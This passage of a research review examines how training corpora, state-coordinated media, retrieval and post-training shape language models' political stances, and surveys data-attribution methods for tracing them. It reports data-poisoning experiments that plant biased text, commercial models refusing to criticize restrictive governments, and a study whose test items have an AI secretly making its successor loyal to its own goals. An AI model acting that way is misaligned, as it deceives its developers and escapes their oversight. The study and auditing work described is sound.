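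The answers of two OLMo versions trained on Dolma correlated with the corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 points, the formula above gives intervals of about 0.28 to 0.77 and 0.36 to 0.80. Squaring the correlations suggests that differences in the corpus account for 32% to 40% of the variation in the models' answers between cases. This is much less than in Ceron and colleagues' work, but the two results may not conflict, because a score for a single case may rest on a couple of hundred documents, while a score for a broad policy averages over many more, which reduces noise.

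Neither version of OLMo correlated significantly with the survey answers. This makes it less likely that the corpus and the model match only because both reflect American public opinion. But Xu and colleagues, who used similar corpora, had trouble ruling out this explanation. Six of the eight assistants correlated significantly with Dolma and two other web corpora. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. For the larger Llama 3 model, the correlation was 0.53 with a corpus resembling its own and 0.48 with Democratic voters, a difference small enough to be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with these corpora, perhaps because it learned other political views from text in other languages.

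Which way a corpus leans also depends on the topic. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, a web corpus, and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. But in RefinedWeb, only 26% of the documents that took a position on free-market policies supported them. Differences in the corpora, topics or labelling methods could explain the disagreement. A single ratio of left to right for a whole corpus can hide topics on which the text is balanced or leans the other way.

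### State-coordinated text in Chinese web data

The political balance of text on the web partly reflects what many people choose to write, but in some countries the government also decides what newspapers publish. In six studies, Waight and colleagues traced this government-controlled text into training data and models.

The first study used two collections of what it calls state-coordinated media. One was 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from China's central government, and the other was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. The study compared both with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX by breaking every text into overlapping five-word sequences and measuring how far the sequences in two texts coincided. Similarity ranged from 0, for texts with no sequences in common, to 1, for texts with the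 same sequences in the same proportions. The cutoff for a match was 0.2. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cutoff and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents matched state-coordinated media, which is the 1.64% mentioned earlier. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the search term, or 2 to 15 times the overall rate. The rate for documents about soccer and the weather was close to the overall rate. CulturaX contains about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

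These percentages count documents that match state-coordinated text, not stances as Ceron and colleagues measure them. Most matching pages contain only some passages of that text, and a page may quote the official line to criticize it. The other 76% or more of documents about leaders don't necessarily oppose the government. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state influences. The match rate was higher for text from Xinhua, the state news agency, and from the main state television news.

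### Counting by web address

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, where a search by web address would miss them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used such a search to build a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of web corpora. The dataset relies on State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over media outlets.

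Counted by address, state media make up 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by comparing text. The two figures are consistent, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The agreement is partly luck, because the teams searched different corpora with different lists of sites, but it suggests that counting by address can miss most of the copies.

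In languages with little text on the web, even the count by address can be high.

| Language | Pages from state media | Part of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
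| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

(The last column multiplies the two before it. "Controlled" refers to editorial control and not to the type of government. The database has put the US agency that runs Voice of America in this group since 2025, while the BBC counts as independent.)

In the English data, the balance within state media changed while the category remained a small share of the corpus. Between 2013 and 2025, controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93% of English-language state media. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. These figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

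Li, Haider and colleagues found that controlled outlets' pages more than doubled in 2016. They attribute the sharper change in late 2024 to publishers, mostly independent ones, that blocked the programs collecting text for these corpora. So a large part of the shift came from one group leaving. (These figures apply the 2025 ratings to every year. With ratings from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

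Coverage of Russia and Ukraine is similarly lopsided. The researchers found 215,984 English-language articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. In most of the ten topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements of fact. One such statement was that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The gap was much smaller in the two countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. These figures cover only state media. Private newspapers, encyclopedias and forums also write about Crimea, so the Russian framing probably makes up a much smaller share of all English text on the subject.

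### Whether models absorb the text

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues used their second study to look for signs that commercial models had memorized state-coordinated text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text. They then gave models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorized if the continuation was a near copy of the original ending. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX.

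This is good evidence that the models trained on text like this, because a model is unlikely to produce ten particular words in order by chance. It doesn't show how much such text they trained on, since the researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorize. A model can also memorize a phrase without taking the side that the phrase supports.

The third study tested for an effect on answers by changing the training data. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of text:

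- news articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, date and length
- a random sample of CulturaX documents of similar length, without state-coordinated text

The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 training documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same English post-training. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

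After 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The researchers saved no earlier version, so fewer articles might have had the same effect. Unscripted news and CulturaX text also made answers more favourable, but less so. In one example, the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy. The model without extra Chinese text and the one trained on CulturaX both said it is. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

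The matched news is the most useful comparison because it shares the scripted articles' language, subject and period. The remaining difference probably comes from how the scripted articles present events. Their consistency may also contribute, as it did for the false rules in Krestnikov's experiments. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

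As with the false posts about bushfires, the number of documents doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining, because the state media came last in training, made up all of the new text, and was in a language the model had barely learned. Waight and colleagues present the study as showing a plausible mechanism. They also repeated it with Llama 3.1, a newer model.

### Asking in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated Chinese text, the effect should be stronger in Chinese than in English, since a model draws more on text in the language of the question. The fourth study tested this prediction, partly through the experiment described earlier, in which research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. Waight and colleagues also had language models judge translated answers from four commercial models.

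| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable 53.5% to 77.8% of the time. The fifth study took real people's questions from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. It found the same tendency for questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

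For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. This excluded languages such as Spanish, whose training text comes from many countries with different media systems. They asked 4,941 questions about these countries and their leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the local language, and compared the results with each country's press freedom score. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

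The pattern mostly held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. It didn't appear when the researchers used the 37 languages to ask about China and the United States, so these languages don't simply produce more positive answers about every government. Waight and colleagues also report replicating studies two, four and six with the newest models at publication. In a smaller test involving vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, they found signs that institutions other than state media can influence models.

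The researchers acknowledge two main limits: they can identify only some state-influenced text, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They argue that no single study is decisive but that the influence of state media is the best explanation for all six results. That conclusion depends on how well other explanations account for the same results.

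### The culture of a language community

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model trained on their writing would then give more favourable answers in Chinese even if its training data included no state media. The third study offers some support for this explanation, because the random sample of Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. But this explanation can't easily account for why scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese news about similar events.

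National pride is a more serious problem for the 37-country study. It would affect answers about a speaker's own country but not about China or the United States, which is the pattern the researchers found. To explain the link with press freedom, pride would also have to be stronger, or at least more visible online, where the press is less free. That is possible, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text they put on the web. A more precise test would replace each country's press-freedom score with the share of controlled media in its language, which Li, Haider and colleagues have measured. Serbian and Norwegian Nynorsk, for example, have similar shares of state media but almost opposite levels of government control.

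Culture and state control are also hard to separate in principle. Governments that script news often also censor criticism, which changes the on-topic share by removing one side. People who grow up with state media may repeat its claims in their own words. Even if a researcher found that ordinary users had written most of the favourable text, they still wouldn't know how much of it originated with the state.

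### Developers' choices

Companies also shape answers directly, for instance by training a model to decline certain requests. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked 10 commercial models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent every request from Australia, so the laws of the user's own country can't explain the difference.

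The Oversight Board says it can't determine what causes a model's refusal to criticize, although such a refusal looks like a product of post-training. Biases in the training data, deliberate restrictions, the interaction of several alignment methods, or some combination could produce the same result. Google's Gemini cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king when it declined to write a flyer, but a model's explanation is not a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about leaders of freer countries.

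When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that permit free speech. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. The same model could therefore seem critical or protective of a repressive government, depending on the question.

A general company policy can't easily explain why one model answers differently in Chinese and English. It could if post-training works less well in some languages, or if the model applies a rule about sensitive topics more often in one language than the other. The experiment with Llama 2 avoids this problem because every version had the same post-training. Models from different developers can still differ greatly. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to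 China for 99% of the questions. That comparison also can't separate the effects of the developer's choices from those of the training data.

### Text that a model looks up

Many chatbots search the web for documents that match the question and add them to the prompt before answering, a process known as retrieval. These documents can change the answer even if the model never trained on them, so retrieval could produce the same differences between languages as training.

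Li, Haider and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models answered with no extra documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from state media. The state media articles moved the answers toward the claims of the country that published them. The effect was strongest when each question came with one country's English-language news for foreign readers. A question in Russian, for example, came with articles from Russian outlets. The researchers measured bias as the relative gap in accuracy between answers in the controlling country's language and those in the other claimants' languages, judging accuracy against Wikipedia. With the English-language news, the gap exceeded 100% for two of the models.

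Mixing articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate. Across all settings, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 cases and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 cases, which is expected because the answers were also judged against Wikipedia.

None of this changed the models' parameters. An audit of a chatbot with web search therefore can't show whether a one-sided answer comes from training or from the pages it retrieved. Retrieval can't explain the Llama 2 results, because the model versions differed only in their training text.

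The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network and that some had linked to its articles. A link shows that the system found the page through search, but not that the network's text was in the training data or that it changed the model's stance. A repeated claim without a link is harder to interpret, because the system may have found it through search without citing it, or the model may have learned it from any of the other sites that carried the same story.

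To show an effect on trained models, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search turned off, and ideally compare models trained before and after the network published a claim. They could also search open corpora for text that matches the network's articles, and test whether models can complete phrases found only in those articles, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media. Positive results would show that the text was in the training data, but measuring how much it changed the model's answers would still take an experiment like the one with Llama 2.

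It is also hard to guess from the network's size how much of its output survives in a training corpus. Deduplication should remove many identical copies, but translations and reworded versions would probably remain. A chatbot that searches the web, by contrast, reads only a handful of pages for each question, so if hardly anyone else has written about an invented event, a single article may be all it finds. The network could therefore get chatbots to cite it with far fewer articles than it would need to shift what a model learns about a widely discussed subject such as the war in Ukraine.

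## Tracing a stance back to training documents

Finding a text in the training data doesn't show that it changed the model's answers. Data attribution methods try to estimate how an output would differ if certain documents had been absent from the corpus or had appeared more often. A reliable method could identify the documents that led a model to its stance on immigration, whereas Ceron and colleagues could only show that stances and corpora lean the same way.

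### Retraining without the documents

The direct way to answer the question is to train the model again without the documents. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, give the usual definition for a single document, which is the change in the model's loss on some output after retraining without it. For a stance, a natural measure is *m*, the log probability of side A's answer minus that of side B's. The effect of removing a group of documents *S* is then

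*m*(trained without *S*) − *m*(trained on everything).

Ranking every document this way would take one training run per document, which is impractical for a corpus of billions. Researchers can do it for small models and large groups of documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mention it without the other.

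Accuracy on facts with at least ten such sentences fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model missed 261 facts that the first had answered correctly, but the net loss was about 100, so it must also have gained about 160 others. (Without Warsaw as a competing answer, for instance, a model may more easily name Prague as the Czech capital.) These figures imply that the first model answered about 660 of these facts correctly, and that the second still answered about 400 of those correctly without the text that should have taught them. The filter probably missed some wordings, and related text can also lead a model to the right answer.

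In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish between three changes a researcher might ask about: removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing the whole data mixture. An estimate of the effect of one change doesn't apply to the others.

### The influence function, step by step

An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of retraining with a document weighted differently. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimize the average loss over *N* documents. The gradient of the average loss, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter, is then zero. Giving document *i* a little extra weight ε adds ε*g*ᵢ to the gradient, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of that document's loss, so the parameters have to move to bring the total back to zero. How far they move depends on the curvature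 of the loss, which is described by a matrix called the Hessian, *H*. For a small ε, the parameters move by −ε*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Removing the document takes away its weight of 1/*N*, so ε is −1/*N* and the parameters move by *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ/*N*. To turn this into a change in the stance, multiply it by *u*, the gradient of *m*:

change in *m* ≈ (1/*N*) · *u*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

In the toy case of the fire, 90 of 100 documents say the fire began in the kitchen and ten say the cellar. The model's only parameter is the log odds of "kitchen", which training sets to ln(90/10), or 2.197. If the log odds are also the measure of stance, *u* is 1. The gradient is 0.9 for a "cellar" document and −0.1 for a "kitchen" document, and the Hessian is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

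Removing one "cellar" document should therefore raise the log odds by 0.9/(100 × 0.09), or 0.100. Actual retraining would raise them by ln(90/9) − ln(90/10), or 0.105. Removing one "kitchen" document should lower them by 0.011, and retraining gives the same figure. A minority document has nine times the influence of a majority one because the model already gives the majority's answer a high probability, so each document with that answer changes the model little. Someone tracing the answer "kitchen" to its sources would find ninety documents with tiny scores, even though together they are the whole reason for the answer.

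The estimate gets worse when several documents go at once:

| "Cellar" documents removed | Sum of single-document scores | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

Removing each "cellar" document makes the remaining ones more important, but single-document scores don't reflect this. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that these scores add up only because the method is a first-order approximation, and that the true effects of retraining need not add up. The error is largest when estimating what the model would say about a contested claim without any of the text on one side, which is what people most want to know. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a group's total can hide differences within the group, and warns against treating influence estimates as definitive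 evidence about individual examples.

### From one parameter to billions

Language models do not meet the formula's assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss can curve downward in some directions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of what retraining would do.

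The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since it would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer. Gradient similarity leaves it out and scores a document by how closely the document's gradient aligns with the output's gradient. Leaving out the Hessian would only rescale the scores in the toy case, but it can change the ranking when there are many parameters. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared.

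Results also depend on the output measure. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a test of how well gradient similarity finds planted training examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.447 when the output measure was the loss on the whole response and 0.728 when it was the margin between possible answers. This favours measuring a stance as a difference between two sides.

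Despite these approximations, influence scores can find text that affects what a model learns. Dai and colleagues scored 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they retrained without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain it. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. For the five patterns that allowed the comparison, it also fell more than when they removed 60,000 sentences containing the pattern. The models had only 67 million parameters, and the experiment tested grammar, not opinions. But if models learn stances in a similar way, a model's position on immigration could depend partly on text that never mentions immigration.

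### TrackStar and the text that moves an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were the first to apply a gradient method to the full pretraining corpus of a model as large as 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, uses the model to compute a gradient for each of the 365 million passages in the corpus, C4. It scales down components that are large for most text or that reflect the question's template, and compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. It then sets all gradients to the same length so that passages with unusually large ones don't dominate. A passage's score is the dot product of its gradient and the answer's gradient. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes but can be reused for any number of questions.

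The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. On about 5,400 factual questions, BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the answer, scoring 0.687 out of 1 against TrackStar's 0.338. They then gave the model one extra training step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83.

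The passage that states a claim is often not the one that most influences the model's answer. For a question about Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language, the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential said that he was born in Amsterdam. When the model wrongly called "présent" an English word, one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English. TrackStar's top ten included a supporting passage for only 28.5% of the wrong answers, and many of those answers were arguably right. The model seems to have guessed many of the others from partial information, so it may make a false claim that no document in its corpus states.

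The extra training step is a limited test because it shows how the finished model responds to seeing a passage again, not how the model would have turned out without that passage. Finding that out would require retraining, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues considered impractical at this scale. They also suspect that the method undervalues text that supports very common facts, because a model learns these facts early and the text produces little gradient by the end of training.

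Sindlinger and colleagues later checked such methods on smaller models, using only facts that a model lost when they removed the relevant sentences from the training data. Even for these facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both halves of the fact, and 66% contained only one. TrackStar did best on facts, but only narrowly.

Newer methods try to reduce computation or handle longer answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model toward an output and another away from it, then compares their losses on the training text. This method avoids computing a gradient for each document and works with open-ended writing, where a stance may show most clearly. Its rankings agreed well with the results of retraining from scratch.

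However, different methods can rank the same documents quite differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. When one method used gradients and the other matched words, accuracy was below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

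### Matching words with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data of the open OLMo models for the exact wording of an answer, without using gradients. The data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in this data and keeps those that are long or contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average response because the program uses a sorted index of the whole corpus.

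A match shows that the model's training data contained those words, and the surrounding document shows who wrote them and in what context. If a model writes that Crimea "rejoined Russia", the tool could show whether the phrase occurs in state news, in an encyclopedia or in an article that quotes it to dispute it. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. The tool also can't show the balance between two sides, since it displays at most ten documents for each matched stretch of text. It misses any text that makes the same argument in other words.

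### Finding planted opinions

In the tests most relevant to stances, researchers plant biased text and check whether a method can find it. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, began with the problem that influence scores change between training runs. They trained a small image classifier twice, swapping the order of two training images between runs. One image had a high score when the model saw it early and a much lower score when the model saw it later. A ranking from a single run may therefore partly reflect the order of the data.

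The f-INE method accounts for randomness in training. At many points during training, it measures how well the gradients of batches with and without a particular example line up with the gradient of a test answer. The example counts as influential if the two sets of measurements are easy to tell apart. An earlier method, LESS, compares only averages.

To test f-INE on opinions, the researchers started with LIMA, a clean set of about 1,000 instructions and answers. They added 50 examples with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and, in a separate test, 50 with subtly negative answers about abortion. After fine-tuning on each mixture, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion. In the Biden test, f-INE ranked over 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of the training data, compared with 44% for LESS. An investigator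 would still have to read about 210 examples to find a little over 30 of the 50 biased ones.

LESS missed, for example, a short story about Biden's childhood that ended by doubting the unity "he often preaches". LESS gave it a score of 0.04 and f-INE gave it 2.64, because the story had a strong effect at a few points in training and little at most others. Slanted text like this is probably more typical of real corpora than open attacks. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's across three training runs.

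A stance is a tendency across many answers, so tracing a single answer may pick up features unrelated to the stance. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a general trait instead. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to "evil" answers, then scored each training example by its influence on that direction. In one case, the model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and remarks about identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to text about law and tax relief, while the new method pointed to text about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

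Kowal and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. On all four datasets, including one of extreme opinions, this reduced the trait more than removing the examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. Someone could try the same with a direction for support of a policy, but they tested only evil and sycophantic answers.

Both tests used fine-tuning, and the biased text made up about 5% of the data in one and half in the other. By comparison, planted text about aircraft and car makers shifted base models when it was only 0.001% of the corpus. Work on political text in pretraining has mostly dealt with whole collections. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) trained two older models further on left- and right-leaning text. The models generally shifted toward the new text, mostly by small amounts. This shows how further training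 on a collection changes a finished model, but not which documents gave the model its original leaning. None of these studies traces a political stance to pretraining documents and then confirms the result by retraining.

### Many weak contributions

A stance on a widely discussed subject may depend on thousands of documents, each with very little influence, which would make such a study difficult. If the toy corpus had 90,000 "kitchen" documents and 10,000 "cellar" ones, removing a single "cellar" document would change the log odds by 0.0001. Differences between training runs could easily hide an effect that small.

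Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that repetition makes supporting documents harder to find. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. For one kind of fact, TRAK, an established gradient method, found about 90% of the supporting documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

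This has partly the same cause as the low scores of "kitchen" documents. The loss has almost no gradient at a token that the model already predicts with confidence, even if that token states the fact in question. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what remains. Yu and colleagues used a different loss, whose gradient doesn't shrink this way, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of supporting documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. BM25 also did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive names and words that real disputes often lack.

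Deleting the highest-scoring documents may also achieve little when the cause is spread across much of the data. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing the top half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many of the high-scoring documents were harmless apart from a few words. When the researchers instead discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

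Tracing a model's stance on a contested claim to a collection, such as one publisher's articles, may be more useful than tracing it to individual documents. One of the ten practitioners Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said that a single training sample was unlikely to be informative in a large dataset.

### What an outside auditor can learn

Auditors of commercial models usually have neither the parameters nor the training data, so they can't compute gradients or search the corpus. They can still measure stances and test whether a model completes distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. Membership tests similarly use a model's outputs to estimate whether it trained on a given text. Panda and colleagues note that some of these tests work on closed models.

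An auditor who suspects a set of documents can rank them by how well they support a model's answer. *DataDignity* (2026) tests this with models trained on invented encyclopedia articles. The candidates include decoys that cover the same topic but lack the facts needed for the answer, so a method that only recognizes the topic will fail. When questions were disguised, for example as role-play, the paper's own method placed the right source in its top ten more often than the best alternative did, by an average of 13.2 percentage points. But even a good ranking shows only where a claim appears. If 10,000 articles make the same claim, finding one that fits the answer is little evidence that it influenced the model.

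More access allows stronger conclusions:

| What the auditor has | Possible test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Phrase completion or membership tests | The text was probably in the training data |
| Answers and suspect documents | Ranking by support for an answer | Which documents contain the claim |
| Parameters and suspect documents | Further training on the documents | The text can move the finished model |
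| Full training data | Word matching, and counts of each side | What the model read, and in what proportions |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Retraining without a group of documents | The group's effect on the stance |

An auditor without this access could study an open model trained on similar web text, but the results would strictly apply only to that model. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report whichever one traces the stance to the documents they want to blame. Auditors can guard against this by naming the method before they see the results.

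A developer could give an auditor a more direct answer by training two small models, one with a named collection of documents and one without. Comparing them would measure the collection's combined effect without an influence function. The developer would have to train each model several times to separate the effect from chance. The result might still understate the effect on a large model, since the planted text about companies had a stronger effect when the model and corpus were larger, at least when that text made up the lowest share of the corpus.

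## What post-training keeps, weakens or amplifies

A developer who compares two such models also has to decide whether to measure them before or after post-training. Many of the effects described so far were observed in base models, but most people use only assistants. Post-training could erase a lean that a model picked up from its corpus. It could also mask the lean, leaving it in the parameters but keeping it out of most answers. Or it could select one of several positions that the model learned in pretraining and make it the usual answer.

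### Planted preferences after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same chat and safety examples, which contained none of the planted text, and then repeated the test of preferences between companies. These are the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus:

| Parameters | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Part that remained |
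|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

At the two lower shares of planted text, the two largest models kept 14% to 21% of a smaller shift. The remaining shift in these models never exceeded 3.3 points, which is small for a test with 20 questions per pair of companies. All six remaining shifts are positive, but the three for each model size are measured against the same unpoisoned model, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting effect than they seem. The amount of planted text also mattered little after post-training, with the largest model shifting 2.3 points at a planted share of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

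The amount of fine-tuning data can't explain why larger models lost more of the planted shift, because it was the same for every model and made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training. Larger models may learn more from each fine-tuning example. The format of the planted text may also matter. Text without speaker labels left a shift of 9.0 points in the smallest model and none in the largest, while text marked "Q" and "A" still left a shift of 2.2 points in the largest.

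This trend may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger. Graf and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't cover preference training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted claims still affected models with up to 7 billion parameters after post-training, so the effect doesn't necessarily disappear in larger models.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

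In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a more lasting effect with much more text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents containing AI-related keywords, about 9% of the corpus, with other web text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The synthetic text made up about 1% of the corpus, or 5.5 billion tokens.

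The main test had 2,671 questions, each offering an aligned action (one that respects the developers' intentions) and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered these situations, with about 2,800 documents per question on each side. The researchers asked every question in four formats and with the answers in both orders.

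All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. The table below shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the models also had a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, telling them to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

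| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The documents about aligned AI lowered the rate by 36 points in the base model and by 22 points after post-training, about 61% of the original effect. The effect also appeared on 1,503 questions about situations the documents didn't cover, where it fell from 34 points to 20 after post-training. Synthetic text alone can't explain the effect, because the documents about misaligned AI covered the same situations in similar numbers and had no such effect. But the researchers trained only one model per condition, and choosing between two described actions is a limited test of behaviour.

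After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned clearly what it looks like. The result could also be specific to one training run, since the same model's misalignment rate had already fallen, for no known reason, late in pretraining, while it was still being trained on such documents.

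Timing seems to matter here, since a tenth as much text had a larger and more lasting effect when it came last. In other runs, the researchers added only 500 million synthetic tokens, about 0.09% of the total, all near the end of base training. Documents about misaligned AI then raised the base model's rate to 67% or 74%, depending on how late they came. After post-training, the rate was about 45% in both cases, still 10 points above the ordinary model's.

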